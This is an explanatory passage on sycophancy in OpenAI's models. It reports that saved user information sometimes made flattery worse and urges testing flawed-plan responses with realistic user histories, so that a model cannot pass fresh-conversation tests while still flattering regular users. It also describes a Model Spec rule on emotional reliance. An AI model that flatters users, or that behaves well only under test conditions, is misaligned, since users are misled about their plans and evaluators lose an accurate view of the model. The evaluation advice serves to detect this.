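Personalization may also increase flattery for the people who reward it. When OpenAI investigated the April update, it found that saved information about users sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The evaluator should test how the model responds to flawed plans both in new conversations and with realistic user histories. Otherwise the model could pass in new conversations but still flatter regular users.

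Finally, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes rules that no user or business customer can override. In October 2025, OpenAI added one that discourages responses that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model, even if a user sees it as a companion. Some people who miss GPT-4o may want a closer companion than this rule allows. OpenAI can adjust the model's tone for them, but it still has to decide how much emotional reliance to accept.
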